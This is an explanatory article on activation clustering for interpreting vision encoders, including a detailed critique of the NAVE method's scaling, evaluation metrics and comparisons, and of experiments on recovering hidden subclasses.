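# Activation clustering as a way to explain how training shapes the internal representations of vision models

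## Activations, clusters and the question about training

Activation clustering is a way to study vision models, which are neural networks that take in an image and return an output such as a label, an outline or a depth estimate. To produce that output, a network turns the image into long lists of numbers called activations. Images that the network processes in similar ways get similar lists. An analyst can collect the lists for many images and group similar ones into clusters. The clusters show which images, or parts of images, the network barely distinguishes, regardless of how people have labelled them.

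Clusters are of interest largely because they may reflect how a network was trained. Two networks with the same design can group the same photographs differently if only one was trained with labels, or if they were trained on different photographs. *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) introduces NAVE, a tool that clusters the regions of an image, partly to inspect such differences.

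### What an activation is

In most vision models, an encoder turns the image into activations, and a much smaller classifier (or other output layer) turns those into an answer. Boubekki and colleagues write the encoder as a chain of blocks, $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_B$, where $f_0$ prepares the image and each later block, itself a group of layers, works on the previous block's output. Block $b$ returns a grid of $H_b \times W_b$ locations with $C_b$ numbers at each. Those $C_b$ numbers are the location's activation. They define a point in $C_b$-dimensional space, so activations can be called similar when their points are close together.

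Clustering studies mostly use two families of encoder. The older is the residual network, or ResNet, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its layers are convolutions, small filters that slide over the grid and compute each output from a small neighbourhood of the input. A short stack of these layers learns a correction $\mathcal{F}(x)$ to its input $x$ and outputs $\mathcal{F}(x) + x$. The blocks that matter for clustering each contain several of these stacks at one grid size, and a ResNet has four such blocks. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the four blocks of ResNet-50 (the 50-layer version) return grids of 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 locations, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers per location. After the last block, the network averages over the 49 remaining locations and passes a single list of 2,048 numbers to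 the classifier.

A vision transformer, or ViT, instead cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into one list of numbers (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224 × 224 image with $P = 16$ gives 196. The network adds one more list, the class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information from all of them. ViT-S/16, a small version used in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), passes these 197 lists of 384 numbers through 12 blocks without changing the grid or the length of the lists. Each block uses self-attention to update every patch's list with information from all the other patches. A patch of blue sky can therefore have a different activation depending on whether the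 rest of the picture shows a bird or an aeroplane.

The analyst can therefore cluster either locations or whole images. In region clustering, each point is one location, so a single photograph contributes 49 points from the last block of ResNet-50 or 196 from ViT-S/16. In image clustering, each point represents a whole photograph, usually by the average of its activations over locations for a ResNet and by the class token for a ViT.

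### Training regimes

An encoder starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside its layers. Training changes the weights step by step to lower a quantity called the loss. The regimes differ in what the loss measures.

In supervised training, the loss measures how much a network's predictions disagree with labels that people supplied. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their ResNets on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, each with one of 1,000 class labels, and the loss was high whenever a network gave the correct class a low probability.

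Self-supervised training uses no labels and creates a task from the images themselves. In DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher", receive different crops of one photograph. The teacher gets only large crops, while the student also gets small ones. The loss is $-\sum P_t \log P_s$, which is low when the student's output probabilities $P_s$ match the teacher's $P_t$. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. Both copies could lower the loss by giving the same output for every image, so DINO adjusts the teacher's outputs to prevent this. BYOL also trains a network to match a slow-moving copy of itself, while MAE hides patches and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled self-supervised training to a ViT with 7 billion weights and report that, with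 those weights frozen, it supports object detection and segmentation better than specialised systems do.

DINO's loss rewards the network only for matching crops of the same photograph, not directly for giving two different dogs similar activations. If dogs still end up in one cluster, the cause is something other than direct training to group dogs. A supervised network with a "dog" label does get something like that training.

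Fine-tuning continues training an already trained encoder on new data, often a much smaller dataset. Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace the old output layer with one that has an output for each new class, then continue training. The encoder's weights can also change, which can change the clusters.

### Two clustering algorithms

The usual algorithm is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, $K$, and the algorithm looks for the assignment of points to clusters that makes the clusters tight, in the sense of a small

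$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x \in S_k}\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2,$$

where $S_k$ is the set of points in cluster $k$ and $\mu_k$ is its centroid, the average of those points. It begins with $K$ provisional centroids, often data points picked at random. It assigns every point to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of the points it has just received, and repeats the two steps until no point changes cluster. Neither step can raise the sum, so the procedure always stops, but not necessarily at the best solution. Different starting centroids can give different clusters, a weakness that Boubekki and colleagues acknowledge in their own tool.

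Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering, needs no random start. Every point begins as its own cluster. At each step the algorithm merges the two clusters $A$ and $B$ whose merger adds least to the same sum of squares, namely

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2,$$

and it stops when $K$ clusters remain. The fraction in front makes it cheap to absorb a stray point and expensive to merge two big clusters at the same distance: it is 1/2 for two single points and 50 for two clusters of a hundred. Ties aside, the same data always give the same result. That was one reason why Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, preferred Ward's method to k-means. They also rescaled every activation to length 1, which leaves only its direction to matter, and got better clusters.

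Nguyen and Kornblith call the method scalable, while Boubekki and colleagues point out that the computing resources needed for hierarchical clustering grow with the square of the number of points. Both positions make sense in context, because the number of points depends on what is being clustered. A thousand photographs give 1,000 points if each image is one point, but 196,000 if each location in a 14 × 14 grid is one.

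Both algorithms return as many clusters as the analyst requests, even from pure noise, so their output doesn't show whether the data contain real clusters. Nguyen and Kornblith had the true classes, and set $K$ to the number of classes times a factor between 1 and 10. Without true classes, an analyst can raise $K$ until the sum of squares stops falling quickly (the "elbow" method), but choosing that point is partly subjective.

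### Purity, AMI and ARI

In a small example, six photographs of terriers and six of spaniels all had the label "dog" during training. Clustering their activations with $K = 2$ puts five terriers and one spaniel in one cluster, and one terrier and five spaniels in the other. Purity is the fraction of photographs whose true class, here the breed, is the most common one in their cluster. In this example it is $(5+5)/12 = 10/12$, or about 0.83.

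That purity is less impressive than it looks. Randomly dividing the twelve photographs into two piles of six gives an average purity of 0.61, because an even mix in each pile scores 0.5 and any other mix scores more. About 8% of these random divisions (74 of the 924 possible ones) do at least as well as the clustering did. Purity also tends to rise with $K$ even when the clusters are no more meaningful. It reaches exactly 1 when every photograph has its own cluster, even though no photographs have been grouped together.

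Adjusted mutual information, or AMI, corrects for this. Mutual information measures how much knowing a photograph's cluster reveals about its true class. If $p(k,c)$ is the share of photographs in cluster $k$ with class $c$, and $p(k)$ and $p(c)$ are the shares of the cluster and the class overall,

$$MI = \sum_{k,c} p(k,c)\,\log_2\frac{p(k,c)}{p(k)\,p(c)}.$$

In the example this comes to 0.35 bits, out of the 1 bit that would settle terrier or spaniel for certain. AMI then subtracts $E$, the average mutual information of random clusterings with the same cluster sizes, and rescales so that a perfect match scores 1:

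$$AMI = \frac{MI - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_K + H_C) - E}.$$

$H_K$ and $H_C$ are the entropies of the clusters and the classes, the average number of bits needed to specify a cluster or a class. Both are 1 bit in the example and $E$ is 0.07, so AMI is 0.28/0.93, or 0.30. With twelve clusters of one item each, the mutual information is 1 bit, but every random reshuffle also gives 1 bit, so the numerator is zero.

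| Clustering of the twelve photographs | Purity | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, 5+1 and 1+5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Two random clusters of six (average) | 0.61 | 0 |
| One cluster | 0.50 | 0 |
| Twelve clusters | 1.00 | 0 |

Purity and AMI compare clusters with true classes. The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, can compare two clusterings with each other, and does so by counting pairs. Suppose someone trains the same network a second time, and its clusters again come out 5+1 and 1+5, but with a different terrier and a different spaniel astray. By purity and AMI the two runs are equally good. Twelve photographs make 66 pairs, and each clustering keeps 30 of them together. Chance alone would make the two agree on $30 \times 30/66 = 13.6$ of those pairs. They in fact agree on 14, which gives

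$$ARI = \frac{14 - 13.6}{30 - 13.6} \approx 0.02,$$

where 1 would mean identical clusterings and 0 is what chance delivers. Twelve photographs exaggerate the effect, since two strays weigh heavily in so small a set. But Nguyen and Kornblith found the same pattern in real networks: separate training runs recovered the true subclasses about equally well, and yet their actual cluster assignments were highly inconsistent.

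### Early descriptions of single models

Researchers first grouped activations to describe one finished model at a time. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) presents a map of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. To make it, the researchers ran a million ImageNet training photographs through the network, recorded the activation at one random location in each, and projected these activations onto a plane so that similar ones stayed close together. They then divided the plane into a grid and used optimisation to generate an image for each cell that would produce roughly the cell's average activation. In a middle layer, the map runs from animal heads through fur and legs to bare ground, beaches and open water. Sand and water are separate in that layer, but in a late layer they combine into something that supports the class "sandbar". The atlas groups activations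 by grid cell rather than with a clustering algorithm, and it can only contain activations that the sampled photographs produce.

Clustering proper began with ACE, also from 2019. According to *Clustering for Explainability* (Lambert, Soni and colleagues, 2024), ACE cuts images into segments, computes the network's activations and clusters them into "concepts", some of which are irrelevant background that the analyst has to remove afterwards. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) clustered whole images instead in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*. They took one layer's activations, optionally summarised each unit over all locations so that an animal's position in the picture, for example, would not matter, divided each unit's values by its largest absolute value, and ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and tolerates noise. They clustered in the full space because reducing it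 to two dimensions discards a lot of information and leaves the viewer to draw the groups by eye. They acknowledged that no pattern will contain every image of a concept and no others, because neither the data nor the algorithm is ever perfect.

### Description, comparison, attribution

None of these methods requires knowledge of how the network was trained. They support a description of which inputs the model groups together. To back up that description, an analyst should show that the clusters persist with a new random start and reappear in new images, and that they match the true classes, where these exist, better than chance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call clustering a "primitive form" of explanation. They grant that it is falsifiable, because one can check how well an input's cluster predicts the model's behaviour on that input, but they deny that it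 traces any causal chain inside the network. Even a well-supported description is not yet evidence that training had any effect, because the activations of a network with random weights also fall into clusters. This may happen simply because some photographs are mostly green.

A stronger, comparative claim is that the model groups inputs this way because it was trained in one way rather than another. Testing this requires at least two models that differ in only one respect, with the same images and clustering procedure used for both. Each model also needs several training runs, because the difference between recipes has to exceed the difference between repeats of one recipe. An untrained copy of the network is the natural baseline for the effect of training as a whole. In a clean test of this kind, Nguyen and Kornblith trained networks on broad labels, each covering four narrower classes,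 then reassigned the narrower classes to the broad labels at random and trained again. The narrower classes became much easier to recover from the clusters, and the reassignment is the obvious explanation because the rest of the recipe was unchanged. By contrast, the largest DINOv3 encoder and a ResNet-50 from 2015 differ in architecture, size, training images and loss, any of which could explain a difference in their clusters.

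Attribution, the claim that particular training examples caused the grouping, is the hardest claim to support. It is easy to make by accident because a standard way to interpret a cluster is to display the training images nearest its centroid, as Boubekki and colleagues do with image patches. Nearness shows that the trained network handles those patches like the rest of the cluster. But the network may have learned to do so from thousands of other images, and might have formed the same cluster without the displayed ones. To test the claim, researchers have to retrain the network without the suspected examples, or estimate the result of doing so (the task of data attribution), and then check whether the cluster still appears.

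## Clustering the regions of an image

Boubekki and colleagues apply NAVE to a trained encoder without its classifier, so the result describes the information a classifier would receive, not how it would use that information. Two earlier papers describe related methods. *ECLAD* (2022) extracts concepts from "local aggregated descriptors", and *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) clusters activations to obtain superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that other explanation methods can treat as single units. The steps below follow the latest revision of the NAVE paper, which differs in places from the first version of November 2024.

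### From blocks to composite pixels

For a single photograph, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. The analyst chooses the blocks. N34 stands for blocks 3 and 4 of the encoder, and N234 for blocks 2, 3 and 4.
2. The encoder processes the photograph, and the program saves the output of each chosen block.
3. The program enlarges every saved output to the grid of the shallowest chosen block, so that each location has one activation from each block.
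4. It divides each activation by its length.
5. It multiplies each activation by $C_{\min}/(1+C_b)$. Here $C_b$ is the number of channels in block $b$ (how many numbers the block returns per location), and $C_{\min}$ is the number of channels in the shallowest chosen block.
6. It joins the activations at each location end to end, which gives one composite pixel per location.
7. It runs k-means on the composite pixels with $K$ clusters.
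8. It redraws the photograph with one colour per cluster. This is the explanation map.

For a 224 × 224 photograph, ResNet-50 with N234 has a shallowest grid of 28 × 28, which gives 784 composite pixels with 512 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,584 numbers each. N34 gives 196 composite pixels with 3,072 numbers each. Block 4 has a 7 × 7 grid, so under N234 each of its activations covers a square of sixteen composite pixels, and any fine outline in the map has to come from the shallower blocks. The map is smaller than the photograph, and Boubekki and colleagues recommend enlarging it by copying the nearest value instead of blending neighbours. Cluster numbers are only labels, so blending clusters 2 and 4 would wrongly produce cluster 3.

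The choice of blocks affects the clusters considerably. In the superpixel paper, Boubekki and colleagues tried different depths of a ResNet-18. Activations from the very start of the network gave clusters that followed strong edges and changes of colour and brightness, and raising $K$ only produced more clusters of the same kind. Deeper activations gave simpler, more abstract regions. Combining depths is a compromise between accurate outlines and regions that correspond to objects.

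Step 4 leaves only the direction of each activation, like the rescaling that Nguyen and Kornblith used. In vision transformers, a few patches can have far longer activations than the rest for no obvious reason in the image. Boubekki and colleagues still find these patches in their maps of DINOv2 encoders, mostly in the background. Since step 4 has already made all the activations the same length, the activations of these patches presumably have unusual directions too.

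### How much each block counts

Steps 4 and 5 together fix the influence of each block. For two locations, the squared distance between their composite pixels, which is what k-means works with, comes to

$$\sum_{b} s_b^2\,(2-2\cos\theta_b), \qquad s_b=\frac{C_{\min}}{1+C_b},$$

where $\theta_b$ is the angle between the two activations in block $b$. The term in brackets is 0 when the activations point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. It has the same range whether a block has 512 channels or 2,048, so any difference in influence comes from $s_b^2$. For N234 on a ResNet-50 the values are:

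| Block | Channels | Weight $s_b$ | Squared weight | Share of the squared distance at equal angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 76% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 19% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 0.250 | 0.062 | 5% |

The blocks therefore contribute in a ratio of about 16:4:1, and the shallowest dominates. The numerator $C_{\min}$ multiplies every block by the same amount, so it changes neither this ratio nor the clusters. An earlier version of the algorithm, which only divided by $1+C_b$, is therefore equivalent.

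According to the superpixel paper, the adjustment is needed because deeper blocks have more channels and would have too much influence if raw activations were joined. That reasoning is sound for raw activations, but step 4 has already scaled every activation to length 1, however many channels it has. Step 5 therefore corrects for the channels a second time and shifts the balance towards the shallow blocks. Boubekki and colleagues warned that too much weight on those blocks would make the regions follow the edges in the picture.

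An invented example shows how this can change a map. Suppose a photograph shows a dog with white and brown fur in snow. The cosine similarity between white fur and snow is 0.9 in block 2, 0.6 in block 3 and 0.2 in block 4. The similarity between white fur and brown fur is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 in the same blocks.

| Pair of locations | Squared distance, normalisation alone | Squared distance, normalisation and scaling |
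|---|---|---|
| White fur and snow | 2.6 | 0.50 |
| White fur and brown fur | 1.6 | 0.96 |

With normalisation alone, the white fur is closer to the rest of the dog. With the scaling added, it is closer to the snow.

Ablations (tests that remove one step and measure the effect) suggest the same, at least for telling classes apart. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Boubekki and colleagues measured how well the clusters predict the class of an image. N234 reached 86.2% with both steps and 90.2% with normalisation alone, so adding the scaling lowered the score by four points. When they used the clusters to locate objects in VOC07, a standard set of photographs with a box drawn around each object, N234 did better with both steps, scoring 60.5 against 59.3 with normalisation alone. A plausible explanation is that block 2 has the finest grid, which helps with outlines, while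 the deeper blocks carry more information about the class. The gain of 1.2 points is small, though, for a method whose result varies with the random start of k-means. In the superpixel paper's own ablation, which relied on looking at pictures, the regions from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 became less meaningful without the two steps, while VGG16, an older convolutional network, did well without either.

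In their account of the scaling in Appendix D of the latest revision, Boubekki and colleagues also wrongly state that blocks 3 and 4 have the same number of channels, which would make the two blocks count equally in N34. In a standard ResNet-50, block 4 has twice as many channels as block 3. The copy of PyTorch's ResNet code hosted by Gemfury sets the base widths of the first three blocks to 64, 128 and 256, and each block in the 50-layer version outputs four times its base width. Some ResNets use dilation, which spaces out the filters so that the last blocks keep a larger grid. This makes the grids of blocks 3 and 4 equal but not their channels, which have base widths of 256 and 512 in the code of one such network on Hugging Face. Under the published formula, N34 therefore gives block 3 about four times as much weight as block 4 in squared distance, so its maps mainly reflect block 3.

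None of this affects a ViT, because its blocks all return lists of the same length and the scaling therefore multiplies every list by the same factor.

### One photograph or a whole class

NAVE can cluster the composite pixels of one photograph or of many photographs together. Per-image clustering gives a map of one scene, but the map's colours have no meaning outside it. Cluster 3 may be grass in one photograph and a wheel in the next. To get clusters that keep their meaning across images, Boubekki and colleagues use per-class clustering. They run a separate k-means on all the training photographs of each labelled class and pool the resulting centroids. They then assign each location in a new photograph to the nearest centroid. Unlike per-image clustering, this method needs labels, which matters when the clusters have to predict those same labels.

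The analyst then names each cluster after the training patches nearest its centroid. For the birds of STL-10, Boubekki and colleagues describe one cluster as plain background, another as body parts and a third as feather patterns, and they also show patches that fit none of these names. Such names call for caution because the nearest patches are the most typical members of a cluster, and those at its edge may look quite different. A deep activation also depends on an area much larger than its own square of the grid, so the feature that put a patch in the cluster may lie outside the patch displayed.

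The body-part cluster first appeared in the superpixel paper, where Boubekki and colleagues applied Ward's method to the bird photographs with ten clusters, using blocks 2, 3 and 4 of a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10. Ward's method has no rule for placing new points, so they added a classifier that assigns each new location to a cluster based on its nearest neighbours among the locations already clustered. The body-part cluster, cluster 8, covered heads, eyes, tails and long feathers. These look different from one another, and Boubekki and colleagues interpret this as the network treating them alike because they all indicate a bird.

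However, cluster 8 also covers a watermark, which isn't part of a bird but is a small detail with strong contrast, like an eye or a feather. This suggests that the cluster may collect fine detail of any kind. The scaling makes this reading more credible, because the three blocks of a ResNet-18 double in width just as those of a ResNet-50 do, and block 2 again has most of the influence.

Checking whether the classifier depends on the cluster could help choose between the readings. The superpixel paper has some evidence from five saliency methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. In correctly classified birds, three of the five gave Cluster 8 the highest average saliency. One of them, LRP, put it at 0.328, against 0.182 for the other clusters. But Integrated Gradients found almost no difference (0.446 against 0.441), and Grad-CAM++ rated Cluster 8 lower than the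 rest. The figures for misclassified birds were similar, with LRP giving 0.312. If Cluster 8 held the network's evidence for "bird", one might expect it to matter less when the network misclassifies a bird, but four of the five methods show little or no drop.

### Predicting the class from the clusters

Boubekki and colleagues test more systematically whether the clusters carry information about classes. For each photograph, they compute the share of locations that falls in each cluster, such as 60% in one and 25% in another. They then train a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, to predict the label from these proportions alone. The proportions don't include where in the photograph each cluster appears.

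On CUB200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, the forest reached 66.0% accuracy with N34, compared with 56.8% for the network itself and 0.5% for guessing. So a short list of proportions holds a lot of information about the species, which supports the method.

The comparison can't establish that the clusters reveal information the network encodes but doesn't use, because the forest has several advantages. Per-class clustering uses the labels to build the clusters, and the forest uses them again to learn from the proportions. The forest also gets information directly from block 3, whereas the network's classifier receives only the output of block 4. It can also use the background. Gulls tend to appear over water and woodpeckers on bark, so the proportions of background could help to identify a species even if the clusters never separated one part of a bird from another. A random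 forest trained on the plain averages of the same blocks, without clustering, would be a closer comparison.

High accuracy also doesn't make the clusters a faithful account of the network. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) point out that checking such an explanation requires a surrogate, a simpler model that computes the network's output from the concepts. A good surrogate reproduces the network's mistakes as well as its successes. The random forest learns the true labels instead. Its accuracy differs from the network's by 9.2 percentage points, so the two must disagree on at least 9.2% of the photographs. A forest that scored 56.8% and made the same errors as the network would have been more faithful. Kumar and Ahuja add that the simplifications that make such a surrogate readable inevitably make it less faithful, and a list of proportions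 is a severe simplification.

### Locating objects

The other main test asks whether the regions coincide with objects. Its measure is AP@50, which depends on the overlap between a predicted box $A$ and a true box $B$:

$$IoU = \frac{\text{area of } A\cap B}{\text{area of } A\cup B}.$$

AP@50 is the share of photographs in which the predicted box has an IoU above 50% with at least one true box. This threshold is fairly strict, since a box that covers exactly half of an object and nothing else has an IoU of 50% and fails.

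On VOC07, Boubekki and colleagues report 63.5 for N34. They compare it with three other ways to divide an image:

- SLIC, which groups neighbouring pixels by colour and position without any network, scores 43.1.
- CONE-SHAP, which runs SLIC first and then clusters the encoder's outputs for the resulting pieces, scores 47.3.
- CRAFT scores 30.5. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, find concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few recurring patterns, so that one location can belong partly to several concepts.

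CRAFT does much worse than SLIC, which is odd because only CRAFT uses the network. The conversion from concepts to regions may be responsible. CRAFT produces heatmaps, and Boubekki and colleagues kept only the top 10% of each heatmap in their comparison on bird photographs. If they did the same here, a compact CRAFT region would cover a tenth of the image and could not reach an IoU of 50% with any object that fills more than a fifth of it. The number of clusters also differs, with $K = 5$ for NAVE and $K = 10$ for CRAFT and CONE-SHAP.

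To turn clusters into boxes, the algorithm first splits each cluster into connected pieces. There are two ways to draw a box for a piece. The outer box is the smallest one that contains the whole piece, so a single thin strand, such as a tail or a stray line of background, can make it much too large. The inner box is centred on the median position of the piece's pixels and extends equally far to both sides until it reaches the nearer end of the piece. If a piece runs from 10 to 110 horizontally with its median at 30, the outer box is 100 wide and the inner box runs from 10 to 50. In one VOC07 photograph from the paper, the same piece has an IoU of 60.5% with its outer box and 4.2% with its inner box.

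The first version of the paper used inner boxes for its main results and gave the outer-box results in a supplement. Outer boxes usually score higher, but the size of the gain varies. For a ViT-S/16 trained with DINO, the VOC07 score rises from 62.7 to 74.3, and for the same architecture trained on ImageNet labels it rises from 68.7 to 74.9. Switching to outer boxes therefore shrinks the apparent advantage of labels from 6.0 points to 0.6. For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the inner-box score at $K = 5$ changed from 52.1 in the first version to 61.2 in the latest revision, which puts it above the outer-box score of 60.8. This is possible, because an inner box can beat an outer one when pieces have long strands. But 61.2 looks out of place beside the scores for $K = 3$ and $K = 7$, which remain at 53.2 and 44.1, so conclusions should not rely heavily on it.

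A larger problem is that the test compares every candidate box with the true box and keeps the one that fits best, whereas a method for finding objects would have to choose without knowing the answer. A photograph with five clusters has at least five candidates, and the advantage grows with their number. If each had an independent 10% chance of fitting, the best of five would succeed 41% of the time and the best of ten 65%. Real regions are not independent, but the untrained baseline, a ViT-S/16 with random weights, shows how large the effect can be. It scores 45.2 with inner boxes and 52.9 with outer ones.

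The score is therefore useful only for comparing methods that all see the true box when choosing their own. NAVE's lead of about 20 points over SLIC is still valid, since both methods do this. The first version also compared NAVE's score of 62.7 with the DINO encoder to the scores of LOST (61.9) and TokenCut (68.8), which find objects in the output of the same encoder, and described the results as on par with the state of the art. The scores do not support that claim, because LOST and TokenCut must choose a box without seeing the true one.

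Even a fair comparison would give high scores only to clusters whose bounding boxes match the boxes people draw around objects. A cluster that traced the outline of a dog but contained none of the dog would get a nearly perfect box. A cluster can also be faithful to the encoder without matching any such object. In the superpixel paper, a network trained on STL-10, which has no class for people, grouped a woman standing by a car with the car's wheels. A test based on boxes around people would count this as a failure, though it may be how the network represents the scene. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object more generally that many concept-based methods assume a network's concepts will match human expectations.

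A different experiment in the superpixel paper gives better evidence that the regions fit objects. Boubekki and colleagues took the heatmaps of five saliency methods on three convolutional networks, averaged each heatmap within the clusters, and drew a box from the result. The heatmap determines the region, and nobody picks the best candidate afterwards. With Grad-CAM++ and a ResNet-18, the share of bird photographs in which the box reached an IoU of 70% rose from 9.9% to 31.0%. Averaging within SLIC regions raised it by only 1.1 points. The clusters increased this share in fourteen of the fifteen combinations of method and network. The exception was LRP on VGG16, where it fell by 8.2 points, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. At a looser threshold of 30%, nine of the fifteen got worse. The clusters seem to sharpen a box that is already in roughly the right place,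 but make some boxes worse where a blurry heatmap would have been good enough.

### k-means or PCA

Before NAVE, researchers often used principal component analysis (PCA) to display what an encoder represents. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. DINOv2 showed the first three components as red, green and blue, and objects stood out in different colours.

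Boubekki and colleagues prefer k-means to PCA, mainly on the basis of example images. With three components or three clusters, the two methods give similar pictures of the representations in a DINOv2 ViT-S/14, but the PCA picture has more mixed colours, which they take as a sign of poorer separation. The PCA picture barely changes after six components, while k-means keeps adding detail as the number of clusters grows. In a picture of a dog on a motorbike, k-means with ten clusters separates the grey fuel tank from grey chairs, so it isn't sorting by colour alone.

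PCA does poorly in these pictures partly because each location goes to the component on which it has the largest absolute score. If the first component separates a dog from its background by giving the dog large positive scores and the background large negative ones, this rule ignores the sign and puts both in the same region. Running k-means on the PCA scores would avoid this.

The first version of the paper also compared the two methods by AP@50, using five clusters and five components, on VOC07 and COCO20k, another collection of photographs with object boxes. In the table below, "registers" are extra lists of numbers added to a ViT to reduce the odd patches with very long activations.

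| Encoder | VOC07, k-means | VOC07, PCA | COCO20k, k-means | COCO20k, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 62.7 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 58.0 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 59.2 | 58.2 | 57.3 | 56.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 67.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 with registers | 66.5 | 70.3 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 63.8 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 65.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers | 65.7 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 68.5 |

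k-means and PCA each score higher in six of the twelve comparisons, and no gap exceeds four points. k-means scores higher for both DINO encoders, and PCA scores higher on COCO20k for every DINOv2 encoder. PCA also scores higher on both datasets for DINOv2 ViT-S/14, the encoder used in the picture that is supposed to show PCA's poorer separation. These scores give no general reason to prefer k-means for a map with five regions. In the example images, the advantage of k-means appears mostly with more than five clusters, and the table has no scores for those maps.

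## Clustering whole images to find classes the labels did not name

Clustering whole images can test an encoder's groupings more directly than using boxes drawn around objects. An experimenter can hide some known classes during training and check whether they still appear in the clusters. This also resembles a practical problem in which one label covers several groups, as often happens in medical images, and a model may do much worse on one of them.

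### Hiding the subclasses

Nguyen and Kornblith take their classes from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry, 2020), a set of benchmarks for testing whether a model handles subclasses missing from its training data. BREEDS arranges ImageNet classes in a hierarchy adapted from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. WordNet groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings", but BREEDS groups classes only if they share some visual features.

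The protocol has five steps.

1. The experimenter picks a benchmark. Entity-13 has 13 broad classes, such as bird, furniture and wheeled vehicle. Living-17 and nonliving-26 have 17 and 26. Each broad class contains four subclasses, which are ordinary ImageNet classes.
2. A network trains for 400 epochs (passes through the training images) with only the broad labels. Entity-13 has roughly 67,600 training images, about 1,300 per subclass.
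3. The network processes held-out photographs, which it did not see in training. The experimenter saves their activations from one layer and rescales each to length 1. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, which makes 200 per broad class.
4. Ward's method clusters the photographs of each broad class separately. $K$ ranges from 4, the number of subclasses, to 40. The larger values allow for groups finer than ImageNet's own classes.
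5. Purity and AMI measure how well the clusters match the hidden subclasses.

Step 4 keeps the broad labels from inflating the score. The network learned from its labels to separate birds from furniture, and clustering all the photographs together would count that separation toward the score.

The subclasses separate poorly under the natural hierarchy. In a preliminary comparison of clustering algorithms, Ward's method reached a purity of 0.368 on entity-13, using unscaled activations from the layer before a VGG-16's classifier. That is not far above chance, since randomly dividing 200 photographs of four subclasses into four equal clusters gives a purity of about 0.31. The scores for living-17 and nonliving-26 were similar, at 0.364 and 0.377.

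### Shuffling the hierarchy

Nguyen and Kornblith did the random reassignment described earlier with the 52 subclasses of entity-13, keeping four in each broad class. AMI rose across the layers of both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, with the largest gains mostly near the end of the network. The same happened when they shuffled living-17. The broad classes became harder to learn, and ResNet-50's accuracy on entity-13 fell from 92.2% to 88.3%.

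Their explanation is that the shuffled labels force the network to learn separate features. Four kinds of bird all have wings and beaks, so a network can label them correctly without telling them apart. If "class 7" consists of a bird, a chair, a trumpet and a pineapple, there is no common feature to use, so the simplest solution may be to recognise each one separately and then give all four the same label.

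A theoretical result in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) supports this. They model an image as a set of patches, where some contain a feature common to the whole broad class, others contain a feature unique to the subclass, and the rest are noise. They prove that a two-layer network trained on broad labels learns only the common feature well, while one trained on subclass labels learns both. The common feature occurs throughout the broad class, so it dominates training and is enough to lower the loss. Shuffling would remove the common feature, leaving only the subclass features to learn, although Hong and colleagues did not analyse that case.

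But shuffling changes the test as well as the training. Under the natural hierarchy, the clustering algorithm has to sort 200 birds into four kinds. After shuffling, it may have to sort 50 birds, 50 chairs, 50 trumpets and 50 pineapples, which would be easier with almost any network's activations. AMI corrects for chance agreement but not for how hard the groups are to separate. So some of the improvement could have appeared even if the new labels had no effect on the features.

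A useful control would be to cluster the activations of an encoder trained without labels, once within the natural groups and once within the shuffled ones. Any difference between the two scores would show how much easier the shuffled groups are to cluster regardless of the training labels. Nguyen and Kornblith report no such control. Clustering the shuffled groups with the naturally trained network would be a worse control, because about two thirds of those groups should contain subclasses from four different natural classes, which that network has already been trained to separate.

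Some evidence suggests that the photographs matter independently of the labels. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, 2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using its 20 official broad classes as labels. In the broad class "vehicles 1", bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. All five had the same label, so the labels alone can't explain why some pairs separated and others did not. When Yang and colleagues merged the 100 classes at random instead, the subclasses separated much better, as in entity-13. They judged the separation from t-SNE plots, two-dimensional pictures that keep near neighbours together but can distort larger distances.

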